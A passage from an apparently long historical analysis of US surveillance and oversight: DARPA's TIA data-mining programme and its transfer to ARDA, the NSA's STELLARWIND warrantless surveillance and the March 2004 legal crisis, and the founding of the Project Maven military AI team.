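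TIA would have searched records to find suspects, whereas an ordinary investigation starts with a suspect and gathers records about that person. Analysts would describe the transactions that a plot requires, such as visa applications, car rentals and purchases of chemicals, and the software would search everyone's records for that pattern. Analysts would identify people only after a match, then pass them on for normal investigation. Most of the records already existed, but private companies held many of them, and the records covered the daily lives of most Americans.

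Searching everyone produces many false alarms because terrorists are so rare. Suppose 1,000 plotters live among 200 million adults, and the software catches 99% of plotters but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 990 plotters and about 200,000 innocent people, so about one flagged person in 200 would be a plotter. David Jensen, one of the programme's researchers, acknowledged that "high numbers of false positives can result", according to *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004).

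DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes TIA as a prototype that would combine tools from other projects in the same office. Genisys would let an analyst question many databases without knowing where the information was stored. Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery would pull names, places and relationships out of text and look for connections between them. Genoa II would help analysts and officials in different agencies reason together. HumanID would recognise people at a distance by their faces, bodies and movements. Other projects translated foreign speech, simulated conflicts with terrorist groups and looked for early signs of a biological attack.

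"TIA" could therefore mean the prototype alone or most of the office's work, and the two had very different budgets. A Pentagon spokesperson put the cost at $10 million. In *Total "Terrorism" Information Awareness (TIA)*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington campaign group, added up the budgets for related projects in DARPA's documents and got $240 million for 2001 to 2003.

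One of the projects, Genisys Privacy Protection, was supposed to protect ordinary people's privacy during these searches. Researchers at PARC, a private research centre, worked on a "privacy appliance" that would sit between the analyst and a private database. The analyst would send a question, get an answer without names, and need further permission to see more. The device would block combinations of questions that could identify someone, and would keep a log that nobody could alter. Someone outside the government would operate the privacy controls.

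Nobody knew whether the privacy protections would work. The National Research Council pointed out that answers that protect privacy in each of two databases may not protect it once someone merges them. DARPA expected its first privacy algorithms by the end of September 2003 and automatic detection of abuse three years later.

Intelligence agencies were already testing TIA's tools on real data. *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels*, by the journalist Shane Harris, describes a classified test network that DARPA set up in February 2002. By August 2003 it had 320 users in 23 places, and the participants included the NSA and the CIA. One Pentagon task force used it to look for connections in interrogation reports from Guantánamo Bay. Robert Popp, the programme's deputy head, said an agency could try out a new tool there within months, whereas formal approval took a year or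 two. DARPA assured Congress that the tests used only artificial data and lawfully obtained government intelligence.

### John Poindexter and the Iran–Contra affair

John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser in the 1980s, headed the programme. As adviser, he oversaw the secret sale of missiles to Iran in exchange for American hostages. The proceeds went to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Congress had cut off military aid to the Contras, and Poindexter and his staff hid both the sales and the payments from lawmakers.

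In 1990 a jury convicted Poindexter of five felonies for lying to Congress, according to Global Issues' *Congress Defunds Controversial 'Total Information' Program*. An appeals court overturned the convictions a year later, without finding that he had told Congress the truth. He had testified to Congress under a promise that prosecutors would not use his words against him, and the court found that this testimony might have influenced witnesses at the trial.

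By 2001 Poindexter was working for a DARPA contractor on early-warning systems for terrorism. On 15 October he pitched a much larger project to DARPA's director, Tony Tether, under the title "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism". He suggested putting the team in a secret government facility behind high fences, and he originally planned to classify the programme. Tether agreed to fund it if Poindexter returned to government to run it.

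DARPA dropped the plan to classify TIA, and Harris reports that going public helped to attract new ideas. An official whom a jury had convicted of deceiving Congress ran this sensitive intelligence project largely in the open. He described it in a public speech in August 2002 and said that transaction records were an important new source of data to mine. DARPA held conferences where companies could learn about the work and bid for it. A federal notice in SAM Daily's *DARPA GENOA II* (2003) lists a $7,285,965 contract won by Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC).

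EPIC still had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get 180 pages showing which proposals DARPA had funded or rejected. In another document EPIC obtained, a senior official at Acxiom, a company that sells personal data, suggested ways to avoid public scrutiny if the company gave data to the government. The NSA said nothing publicly about its part in the tests. A former official told Harris that Michael Hayden, then the NSA's director, feared that attention to Poindexter's research would lead people to ask what the NSA was doing.

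### The public fight

Technology journalists had written about TIA before *The New York Times* brought it to wide attention in November 2002. The columnist William Safire warned that every purchase, prescription and email would go into a government file. He wrote that this would happen "in the next few weeks", according to Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*, although DARPA did not expect to finish the prototype until 2007. He also reminded readers of Poindexter's role in Iran–Contra. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld then barred Poindexter from speaking in public, so the programme lost its main advocate as criticism grew.

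In January 2003 the Senate adopted an amendment by Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon. The final version, which became law in February, gave the Pentagon 90 days to report on the programme or lose its funding, unless the president intervened. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, the report had to explain how well the technology was likely to work and how it would affect privacy. The law also barred any agency from using TIA on Americans without approval from Congress.

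DARPA delivered the report on 20 May and renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness, saying the old name had made some people think the government was compiling dossiers on citizens. In the report, DARPA admitted that using the tools on Americans' data would raise significant privacy issues, but said any analysis of those issues was preliminary because the research was at an early stage.

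The Pentagon had also created two groups to oversee the programme, one made up of its own officials and the other, the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee, made up of outside experts who advised the secretary. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) found that officials had taken specific steps on privacy only after Congress and the public began asking questions. DARPA had not carried out a privacy impact assessment, which sets out how a new system will protect personal information, and its three main contracts for the prototype did not require any work on privacy.

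The inspector general's auditors thought DARPA should have done a privacy assessment, because senior Pentagon officials had talked about giving the technology to the police. The law did not require an assessment for intelligence systems, and the inspector general did not find that anyone had violated privacy rules. DARPA's director replied that his agency was not building a system for the police, and that Congress would have to approve any police use.

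In July 2003 the Senate voted unanimously to block the programme's funding, although the administration lobbied to keep it. Later that month Wyden and another Democratic senator, Byron Dorgan, drew attention to FutureMAP, a project in Poindexter's office to create a market where people could bet on events such as terrorist attacks. Economists had praised the idea because betting markets can forecast elections and sales well, but it was a political disaster. The Pentagon cancelled FutureMAP at once and forced Poindexter out less than two weeks later.

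### The closure and its exception

In September a conference committee, the group of senators and representatives that settles differences between the two houses' bills, agreed the defence budget for 2004. In its *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), published in the Congressional Record, the committee ordered Poindexter's office to close immediately. It let DARPA keep only four of the office's lines of research: two on war games, one on detecting biological attacks and one on processing foreign speech and text. The Senate passed the bill 95 to 0, according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003).

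Section 8131 of the bill banned any department from spending money on TIA. It also covered "any successor program" and the individual components DARPA had developed, so officials could not have saved TIA just by changing its name or moving it to another agency.

But the same section made an exception for a programme of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism. The programme was described in a classified annex and funded through the National Foreign Intelligence Program, the shared budget of the intelligence agencies. The agencies could deploy the tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. These limits applied to deployment, so research could continue. Nothing in the public text required the agencies to continue the research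 on privacy.

### Where the work went

When Sniffen, an Associated Press reporter, tried to trace the projects in February 2004, congressional officials would not tell him which ones had survived. People who knew the contracts said that some of the 18 projects under Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, one of Poindexter's most contentious programmes, had moved to intelligence offices.

Sniffen also described the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which had offices inside the NSA's headquarters and sponsored research for all the intelligence agencies. It employed eight technologists. Its budget was secret and the official directory of federal departments did not list it, though it had a website. In September 2002 ARDA had awarded $64 million in contracts for a programme called Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, and at least six of the contractors had also worked for Poindexter.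 Former officials told Harris that the programme was a spin-off from TIA. But ARDA started the programme a year before Congress acted, so it was a parallel effort that Congress left alone rather than a way around the ban.

Two years later, Harris's *TIA Lives On* (National Journal, 2006) revealed the names and contracts of the projects that had moved, drawing on documents and unnamed intelligence sources. In late 2002 Hicks & Associates, a subsidiary of SAIC, had won a $19 million contract to build the TIA prototype. After the vote in Congress, Brian Sharkey, a Hicks executive and the friend who had helped Poindexter sell the original idea, emailed his subcontractors. He wrote that a "new sponsor" had come forward and that the work would now be called Basketball. Harris's sources confirmed that the sponsor was ARDA. Another Hicks employee reminded staff that TIA "has been terminated and should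 be referenced in that fashion".

A public Pentagon document described Basketball in exactly the same words as the original TIA contract and showed that its funding continued until at least September 2004. Genoa II also moved to ARDA and became Topsail. SAIC won another $3.7 million for that work in October 2005, but by February 2006 the office that ran the contracts was cancelling Topsail for lack of money.

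| Project | Planned funding | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| TIA prototype | $53.8 million, 2003–2005 | Moved to ARDA as Basketball |
| Genoa II | $50.8 million, 2003–2005 | Moved to ARDA as Topsail |
| Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery | $44.6 million, 2002–2005 | Some of its projects moved to intelligence offices |
| Genisys Privacy Protection | $13.8 million, 2003–2005 | Ended |
| HumanID | $32.2 million, 2002–2004 | DARPA had to stop |
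| Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment | $41.7 million, 2002–2004 | Stayed at DARPA |
| FutureMAP | $8 million, 2004–2005 | The Pentagon cancelled it in July 2003 |

ARDA also took over the test network and renamed it. By December 2004 the NSA had at least 15 places on it, more than any other agency. Harris reported in June 2006 that ARDA had dropped the privacy research, including the plan for audit trails that would have permanently recorded any abuse. This account rests largely on one reporter's sources, and the National Research Council cites Harris when it describes the transfer. But the council adds that PARC's work on the privacy appliance ended when Congress stopped the funding.

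The closure was at least partly real, since some researchers lost money. The head of one company told Sniffen that it had left an "enormous seven-figure deficit" in his budget. Harris found no document showing that the NSA had used TIA's tools in its warrantless surveillance inside the United States during the same years.

### Did openness work?

Wyden called the closure "a huge victory" for civil liberties, according to *Congress Shuts Pentagon Unit Over Privacy*, and the events of 2003 support his view. Because DARPA published its plans, journalists and campaigners could read them, and Congress could demand a report and then cut off the money. Public pressure also led the Pentagon to set up the advisory committee and adopt other privacy measures it had previously neglected. Within a year of the first big newspaper stories, Congress had stopped DARPA from building a system to search Americans'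 commercial records. Outsiders could not have stopped the CIA's MKULTRA programme this way in the 1950s, because almost none of them knew about it.

The National Research Council judged that Congress had driven the Pentagon's data mining out of public view, freed it from earlier legal restrictions, blocked money for privacy research and weakened the public debate. It quoted the legal scholar K.A. Taipale, who had feared a "pyrrhic victory". IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* reports that David Sobel, EPIC's general counsel, supported closing the office but thought that doing so "drives them underground".

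The council somewhat overstated the loss of legal restrictions, because section 8131 itself limited where agencies could deploy the tools. The council was more accurate about privacy, since the research meant to protect ordinary people ended while the prototype and the network survived.

Defenders of the transfer reply that Congress knowingly allowed it. Senator Ron Wyden's *Congress to Eliminate "Total Information Awareness"* (2003), a press release celebrating the closure, states that intelligence agencies could still use TIA's technology for foreign intelligence. Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) quotes Senator Daniel Inouye, who said that the negotiators had agreed to let the classified work continue and that it had all the usual safeguards for citizens' civil liberties. Fox News' *Pentagon Terror Surveillance Project Sharply Trimmed* reported that week that some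 of the research seemed to be moving to other agencies.

The reply is a good answer to the charge that officials defied Congress, because Congress wrote the exception and provided the money in a public law. On the available evidence, Congress authorised the transfer, and the new code names and the email to Hicks staff show only that people wanted to hide the transfer from the public. In the CORONA case, by contrast, the Air Force pretended to cancel a project and the CIA secretly continued it.

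But Congress could approve a type of work without most members knowing which projects it covered. In February 2006 Wyden asked at a public hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee whether Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. The director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI said they didn't know. Hayden, by then the deputy director of national intelligence, offered to answer in closed session. Wyden may have known the answer already and wanted it on the record, but the public could no longer follow the work.

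House members could read the classified list of intelligence programmes and their funding only at the intelligence committee's office, as one member reminded colleagues in the Congressional Record (2003). A few months earlier, anyone could read DARPA's schedule and budget for each TIA project.

Officials might well conclude from this that it is safer to keep quiet. Poindexter's office gave speeches, published its plans and lost almost everything, while ARDA, which worked on similar software with some of the same contractors, drew little attention and kept its $64 million programme. But publicity wasn't the only difference between them. ARDA had no director with a history of deceiving Congress and no betting market on terrorism, and it said it gave its researchers no government or private data. A public programme under someone else might have survived with tighter rules.

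The advisory committee published its report in May 2004, eight months after Congress had closed the programme it was set up to review. The report recommended new laws to protect civil liberties and proposed that agencies get approval from a special federal court before mining data that could identify Americans. These rules would have applied to any agency that did such work. In the same month, Congress's auditors counted almost 200 data-mining projects running or planned across the government.

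Congress could also have protected the privacy research in 2003 by making the classified money depend on it. DARPA's budget request for 2004 included only $4 million for that work, compared with $20 million for the prototype. Such a condition would have kept the research going, but only the few people with access to the classified programme could have checked that ARDA was doing it.

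## The warrantless surveillance programme: control from the White House, 2001–2007

While DARPA was developing its data-mining software in public, the NSA was secretly collecting phone calls, emails and communications records inside the United States without court orders. President George W. Bush authorised the programme, code-named STELLARWIND, on 4 October 2001. White House officials drafted the orders, decided who could know about them, and kept the legal reasoning from the NSA.

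Most of the public evidence comes from a review that Congress ordered in 2008. The Inspectors General of the Justice Department, Defense Department, CIA, NSA and Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2009) conducted about 200 interviews. The government published a short version of their findings in July 2009 (FAS, *IG Report on "President's Surveillance Program" Released*, 2009). It released a fuller, censored version in 2015 after *The New York Times* sued, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG).

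The NSA's inspector general wrote a separate account of the agency's part (NSA Office of the Inspector General, 2009), and the press published an uncensored working draft of it in June 2013 (ACLU, *Draft NSA IG Report*, 2013). Several of the programme's main defenders, including David Addington, the vice president's counsel, and John Yoo, who wrote the first legal opinions, declined to speak to the joint investigators or did not reply. The reports therefore lean towards the views of people who came to doubt the programme.

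### What the NSA collected

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires the government to get an order from a special court, which meets in secret, before it wiretaps anyone inside the United States for foreign intelligence. Bush's order let the NSA collect the content and metadata of phone calls and internet messages without a court order. Metadata shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said.

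To collect the content of communications, NSA staff needed probable cause to believe that one party was in Afghanistan or involved in international terrorism. Under FISA, a judge would have made a similar decision. Between 2001 and January 2007, the agency targeted about 37,700 phone numbers and internet addresses, 8% of them in the United States, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General.

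The NSA collected metadata in bulk, mostly about people nobody suspected of anything. Analysts started from a suspect's number and looked up everyone it had contacted, then everyone those people had contacted. If each person had 50 contacts, two steps would reach about 2,500 people. The agency estimated in 2006 that its analysts would see one in every four million of the phone records it held.

The NSA needed telephone companies to supply the data, and three of them gave it access to about 81% of international calls into and out of the country. One company asked for the attorney general's written opinion and got a letter directing it to comply. Two others considered helping but stayed out, one of them because it feared lawsuits.

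The wording of the first order allowed the NSA to intercept calls made entirely within the United States. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, had not realised this until Addington pointed it out. Hayden told him the NSA would not intercept such calls. He said it was a foreign intelligence agency, and that he would demand such strong evidence for a domestic target that he might as well go to the court.

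### How the White House renewed it

Bush signed 43 authorisations between October 2001 and December 2006, each lasting roughly 30 to 60 days. Before each renewal, intelligence analysts wrote a memo on the current terrorist threat. In the early years, the CIA director's chief of staff then added a paragraph recommending the surveillance. He recalled that either Addington or the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, first gave him the paragraph. Lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel checked whether the threat was serious enough to make warrantless searches reasonable under the Constitution. The attorney general then certified the order "as to form and legality", and the president signed it.

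A senior Justice Department lawyer told the inspectors general that the renewals existed mainly so that officials would keep reviewing the programme's value. But the threat memos did not routinely assess whether the surveillance had helped against earlier threats, so in practice the procedure tested whether al-Qaeda was still dangerous, which nobody doubted. When the CIA's acting general counsel thought a draft made too weak a case, he asked the analysts for more information about threats or for revisions. No CIA director ever refused to sign a memo.

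The law did not require the attorney general's certification. Gonzales said he wanted it partly to reassure the NSA, which was doing something new, and partly because it would help politically if Congress or an inspector general ever investigated. The signature thus gave legal cover to everyone below the president, as long as the attorney general kept providing it.

### Who was allowed in

Hayden could clear operational staff at the NSA, the CIA and the FBI for the programme, and later delegated that power to its manager. But he needed White House approval to clear a member of Congress, a judge or his own agency's inspector general.

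Officials gave operators access to the programme quickly but took longer to admit most reviewers. By January 2007 more than 3,000 people had held a clearance for it, including 1,936 from the NSA, 64 from the Justice Department and 14 from the surveillance court.

| Who might have objected | When they were admitted | Time since the programme began |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general; NSA general counsel | 4 October 2001 | Same day |
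| Heads of the two intelligence committees in Congress, from both parties | 25 October 2001 | 3 weeks |
| Presiding judge of the surveillance court | 31 January 2002 | 4 months |
| NSA inspector general | August 2002 | 10 months |
| Jack Goldsmith, head of the Office of Legal Counsel | 17 November 2003 | 25 months |
| James Comey, deputy attorney general | By 1 March 2004 | 29 months |
| Justice Department lawyers who prosecuted terrorism cases | Mid-2004 | Over 2½ years |
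| The court's other judges | January 2006 | Over 4 years |

Until May 2003 only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI knew of the programme: Attorney General John Ashcroft, Yoo, and James Baker, who ran the office that applied to the surveillance court for warrants. Yoo's supervisor was never given access to it. Comey's predecessor as deputy attorney general was never given access either, although Ashcroft asked the White House to grant it.

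Yoo finished his first opinion on the actual programme on 2 November 2001, four weeks after it started. He wrote that FISA could not restrict the president's constitutional power to search without a warrant for national security. He acknowledged that the opinion had skipped his office's usual review because of secrecy and lack of time. The Justice Department's inspector general later called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on a single lawyer, and found that the lack of review had contributed to legal analysis that was at least factually flawed.

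The NSA's lawyers never saw that analysis in full. The agency's general counsel, Robert Deitz, told Hayden on 5 October 2001 that he believed the order was legal, but his office did not formally record its reasons. When Deitz asked to read Yoo's opinion, Addington refused but read him a few paragraphs over a secure phone. In December 2003 the NSA's inspector general and deputy general counsel asked a Justice Department official for the opinion. Addington turned up at the meeting unexpectedly and refused again. The inspector general called the secrecy "odd", but he and the lawyers said it had not stopped them doing their jobs. They believed they could judge the programme's legality for themselves.

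Secrecy also caused mistakes at a lower level. Most NSA operational staff, including the official who approved targets for content collection, could not read the president's order and relied on lawyers' summaries. The NSA's inspector general identified this as a main cause of two early violations. After he pressed Hayden, the agency began giving key managers a letter explaining what they were allowed to do.

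### What overseers could do with what they knew

Hayden said he and his colleagues pushed from the start to inform Congress and the court, and that the White House agreed after some hesitation. By January 2007 he and his successor had given 49 briefings to members of Congress and their staff. Hayden recalled that nobody ever told him to stop. His account probably overstates how far the legislators endorsed the programme, since those who stayed silent in a secret briefing may have had doubts or not understood it.

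The court learned of the programme because Baker noticed "strange, unattributed" language connected with a warrant application. Information from STELLARWIND was getting into the government's ordinary applications, so judges were reading evidence from a source they did not know existed. Baker had a professional duty to be candid with the court. The White House let Hayden brief the presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, in January 2002, and his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, that May.

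Neither judge ruled on whether the programme was legal, because the government had not brought a case about it. They tried to keep the programme separate from the court's own work. Kollar-Kotelly ordered the Justice Department to remove STELLARWIND-derived information from its applications. Baker then had to ask his staff to change documents without telling them why. He told them they need not sign anything that made them uncomfortable, and he sometimes had to reassign a case. Kollar-Kotelly asked the White House to clear more judges, without success.

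Until mid-2004, the White House also kept the programme from the lawyers who prosecuted terrorism cases, although prosecutors must give defendants certain evidence the government holds. The Justice Department's inspector general recommended that the department consider whether it needed to re-examine old cases for material it should have disclosed.

The NSA's inspector general was the most active overseer once he was admitted to the programme. He reviewed its controls, investigated violations and persuaded officials to hold monthly meetings about problems. In early 2003 he discovered that the agency had not reported some violations to the usual oversight officials, because none of them were cleared to read the report. Until then, the NSA had stated in its quarterly reports that its director knew of no unlawful surveillance beyond what the reports described. From March 2003 it added the words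 "except as disclosed to the President" and sent notices of violations to the White House.

### The crisis of March 2004

Yoo left the Justice Department in May 2003. The White House chose Patrick Philbin, another department lawyer, to take over his role. Philbin found that Yoo had ignored a section of FISA that allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. That section contradicted Yoo's assumption that FISA did not expressly cover wartime. In August Philbin told Ashcroft that the legal analysis had problems, but thought its conclusions were probably right and advised him to keep certifying the programme.

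Goldsmith took over the Office of Legal Counsel that October. Philbin pressed hard for the White House to give him access to the programme, and Addington made Philbin justify the request. Goldsmith shared Philbin's concerns and thought Yoo's reasoning was poor, but he had not concluded that the programme was illegal, so he advised Ashcroft to certify the renewals of December 2003 and January 2004.

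In December Goldsmith and Philbin took their doubts to Addington and Gonzales, who said they would "pull the plug" if the problems proved serious enough. When Goldsmith asked them to give Comey access to the programme, they "bristled", according to his notes from the time, but they agreed in late January.

Comey concluded that the doubts were justified. He was particularly troubled that Yoo's analysis meant ignoring an act of Congress without fully informing Congress. On 4 March he discussed the programme with Ashcroft over lunch, and Ashcroft agreed with him. Three hours later Ashcroft fell ill and went into hospital. The next day Goldsmith advised in a memo that Comey could use the attorney general's powers. Gonzales was on the memo's distribution list.

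The current authorisation was due to expire on 11 March. Goldsmith, Philbin and Comey reread Yoo's opinions and decided they did not accurately describe what the NSA was doing. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General, the Office of Legal Counsel could defend three of the four kinds of collection, but concluded that FISA and the criminal wiretapping law prohibited the way the agency was collecting internet metadata in bulk. NSA leaders and lawyers had reasoned that the agency did not "acquire" a communication until an analyst selected it, so it could gather everything first.

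On 9 March Gonzales asked Goldsmith to support a 30-day extension, and Goldsmith refused. At another White House meeting that day, Vice President Dick Cheney suggested that the president might renew the programme without the Justice Department. FBI director Robert Mueller replied, "I could have a problem with that."

The next afternoon Cheney and other officials briefed eight congressional leaders, without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Gonzales said the consensus was to continue. Bush then sent Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, to Ashcroft's hospital room with the authorisation in an envelope. Ashcroft's staff warned Comey, who hurried there with Goldsmith and Philbin and arrived first. Ashcroft told Gonzales and Card that he objected to the programme and that in any case Comey was now the attorney general, and they left without his signature.

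Bush renewed the programme the next morning, 11 March. Gonzales certified it in the attorney general's place, and the order explicitly relied on the president's power as commander in chief. Addington asked Hayden whether the NSA would carry it out. Hayden said it would, citing the support congressional leaders had given the day before, the programme's value and his own lawyers' view that it was legal.

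Comey, Goldsmith, Mueller and several others considered resigning, partly because of how the White House had treated Ashcroft. Mueller handwrote a letter withdrawing the FBI from the programme. On 12 March Comey told Bush about the legal objections, and came away thinking that White House staff had not fully informed the president. Mueller then told Bush that he might resign. Bush told him to work with Comey to resolve the legal concerns.

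Comey chose not to order the FBI out of the programme, relying on Goldsmith's advice that the president's legal decision bound the whole executive branch. But on 19 March Bush withdrew the NSA's authority to collect internet metadata in bulk, and the agency stopped a week later. In May Goldsmith completed a new opinion that defended the programme as it then operated. He argued that Congress had expressly authorised such surveillance of al-Qaeda when it approved the use of military force after the attacks.

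### From presidential order to court and statute

The NSA went without bulk internet metadata for less than four months. Justice Department and NSA lawyers based an application to the surveillance court on FISA's rules for devices that record the numbers a phone dials. Judge Kollar-Kotelly approved it on 14 July 2004. The order gave the agency essentially the same power as before, but named the data links it could use and limited who could see the results. The court later found that the NSA had "violated its own proposed limitations" from the first day.

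*The New York Times* revealed part of the programme in December 2005, and Bush confirmed it the next day. The publicity led one telephone company to say it would rather hand over call records under a court order than at the president's request. The court issued the order in May 2006. In January 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had been checking new call records every day against a list of numbers, most of which did not meet the court's standard of suspicion.

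Bringing the content of calls and messages under FISA was harder. In January 2007 one judge let NSA officials decide which foreign numbers and addresses met the legal standard, subject to the court's review. That spring another judge refused to renew the arrangement because he thought FISA reserved the decision for the court. The NSA could then monitor only about 3,000 foreign numbers and addresses, compared with 11,000 under the president's programme. In August Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let the NSA target foreigners abroad from inside the United States without individual orders. The longer-lasting FISA Amendments Act replaced it in 2008. The inspectors general described the powers Congress granted as broader than those in the secret programme.

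### ThinThread

Some NSA staff believed the agency could have analysed this kind of data while better protecting Americans' privacy, and they had built a prototype, ThinThread, before the attacks. William Binney, one of its designers, has said since leaving the NSA that ThinThread encrypted Americans' identities until a court approved access. He also said that the agency rejected the system, then used part of it for STELLARWIND without the encryption.

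The NSA had chosen a larger project called Trailblazer, which relied mostly on commercial technology and was not due to begin working until the 2009 financial year. A complaint to the Pentagon's fraud hotline alleged that Trailblazer had wasted money and that the agency had ignored solutions to urgent national security needs. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General investigated both systems and reported its findings in *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER And THINTHREAD Systems* (2004).

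The NSA's director rejected much of the audit. He replied that the world's most advanced experts in codebreaking had assessed the situation and were confident in the agency's actions. NSA managers complained that the audit left out significant information and contained errors. The agency refused two of the six recommendations and partly accepted the other four.

The auditors reported that many interviewees had asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals from managers. They also cited a March 2002 assessment that recommended writing technical and user documentation before the NSA deployed ThinThread, which suggests that the prototype wasn't yet ready for general use. Censors blacked out most of the findings, and the audit was mainly about how the NSA developed and bought technology. The released text does not confirm Binney's account of the privacy protections or of what happened to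 them. The NSA inspector general's draft identifies MAINWAY as the main software for tracing contacts in STELLARWIND and does not mention ThinThread.

### Urgency and presidential power

The programme's defenders had a serious practical argument that FISA was too slow and too broad. In late 2001 many officials expected another attack within weeks, and the NSA waited four to six weeks on average for data under an ordinary FISA order. An emergency request still took a day or more, because several sets of lawyers had to check it first. By then a suspect might have changed phones. The NSA also needed a FISA order to read a foreigner's email if it intercepted the message at a company inside the United States, a situation Congress could hardly have foreseen when it passed the law in 1978.

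Hayden told the Senate in 2006 that the programme would almost certainly have identified two of the hijackers before the attacks. The constitutional argument for the programme was that the president, as commander in chief, must be able to intercept an enemy's messages in wartime, and that Congress cannot take this power away. Most of the programme continued even under Goldsmith's narrower legal theory.

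Urgency explains the first few authorisations much better than the later ones. Congress was willing to change surveillance law quickly and amended FISA in the Patriot Act in October 2001. The House intelligence committee had asked the NSA in September for help drafting an amendment to allow wiretaps without court orders. The agency's general counsel wrote to Gonzales about the idea, and investigators found no record of a reply. Some evidence suggests officials feared a public debate would reveal the NSA's methods. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded there had been good reasons to start moving the programme under FISA before March 2004.

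The programme's results also fell short of its defenders' expectations. An FBI study found that 1.2% of a sample of the programme's leads from 2001 to 2005 had made a significant contribution, such as identifying a terrorist. A second study, covering August 2004 to January 2006, found no such leads. Mueller still thought the programme useful and said he would not judge it by its percentage of hits.

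Secrecy reduced the programme's value. At the CIA, the first people given access included too many senior managers and too few analysts who could use the information. NFOIC's *New York Times Gets Stellarwind IG Report Under FOIA*, a repost of the newspaper's story, also reports that many intelligence officials struggled to name a specific attack the programme had stopped.

### Did cautious professionals restrain it?

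Careful officials at the NSA mostly helped the programme run smoothly, although Goldsmith later argued that career officials and lawyers tend to restrain secret programmes. Hayden promised his staff that the agency would do exactly what the order allowed and "not one electron or photon more". Lawyers rejected targets that did not meet its terms, and the inspector general found no intentional misuse. These officials were checking whether staff followed the order. They had been told that the attorney general had approved it, and their own lawyers agreed that it was legal. Hayden did refuse to intercept purely domestic calls, which is the clearest early case of someone at the agency declining a power that the White House had offered.

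The lawyers who challenged the order were political appointees at the Justice Department, and they won a concession only after the programme had run for 29 months. Bush stopped one of the four kinds of collection, but it resumed that summer with a judge's approval. The lawyers' threat to resign seems to have mattered more than their legal advice, since Bush had renewed the programme despite the advice and changed it only after Mueller and Comey spoke to him. Unlike a secret memo, the simultaneous resignation of the FBI's director and much of the Justice Department's leadership would have been public.

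The White House could also have prevented the challenge. It had chosen Philbin, but Goldsmith and Comey could join the review only because Addington and Gonzales gave in to repeated requests. If they had kept refusing, Philbin would have been the only lawyer in the department reassessing Yoo's work, and he had advised Ashcroft to keep signing.

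## Project Maven: a fast-track office for military AI, 2017–2026

On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, signed a two-page memo setting up a team, which became known as Project Maven, to apply image-recognition software to drone video. One of its products, the Maven Smart System, helped American forces strike thousands of targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Unlike the White House officials who ran the warrantless surveillance programme, Work gave the Pentagon's general counsel a seat on the steering group. Breaking Defense (2017) published the memo before the end of the month.

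### A team outside the normal buying system

American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed far more than analysts could watch, and some footage was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work wanted software to review the footage first. His instructions, in the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), were to detect and classify objects in drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State, and to deliver in "90-day sprints". The first versions looked for 38 classes of object, according to the Department of War.

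Work put the team in the office of the under secretary for intelligence, where the director for warfighter support ran it. The team reported directly to Work every month, and he wanted the first report within five days. He did not explain his choice of office, but it placed the team close to its first users, the military intelligence analysts who watched the video.

His reason for avoiding the normal acquisition system is clearer. He wrote that the Pentagon had to "move much faster" on AI, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted in an early account of the project that most defence programmes take years or even decades to reach the battlefield. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who led the team day to day, thought officials were too used to buying tanks. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, told The Wire China that Cukor was ready to stake his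 career on changing this.

Work approved Maven as a shortcut, which he had the power to do, and it was open to overseers. Congress had told the Pentagon four months earlier to use teams that cut across its departments. Work also sent his memo to the inspector general, the director of operational testing and the office that deals with Congress.

### How the shortcut worked

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the fullest public account of the method. About 70% of the money came through a standing call for research proposals at the Army Research Laboratory. Under this kind of contract, the team could set a goal for the next 90 days instead of writing a fixed requirement years ahead. The main contractor, ECS Federal, hired software companies for particular goals and could drop them later. Sometimes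 several companies worked on the same task so the team could compare results.

The development cycles matched the dates of military exercises, so soldiers tried each version soon after the engineers finished it. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers and went on deployments. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, they could tell the developers directly.

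Maven needed protection from senior officials. Robert Work supplied money and political cover, and General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, judged the team by how efficiently his troops could find and hit targets rather than by a schedule of software milestones. Other officials complained that the quick contracts disrupted the Pentagon's usual consultation, and intelligence staff lost money they had planned to spend on analysis.

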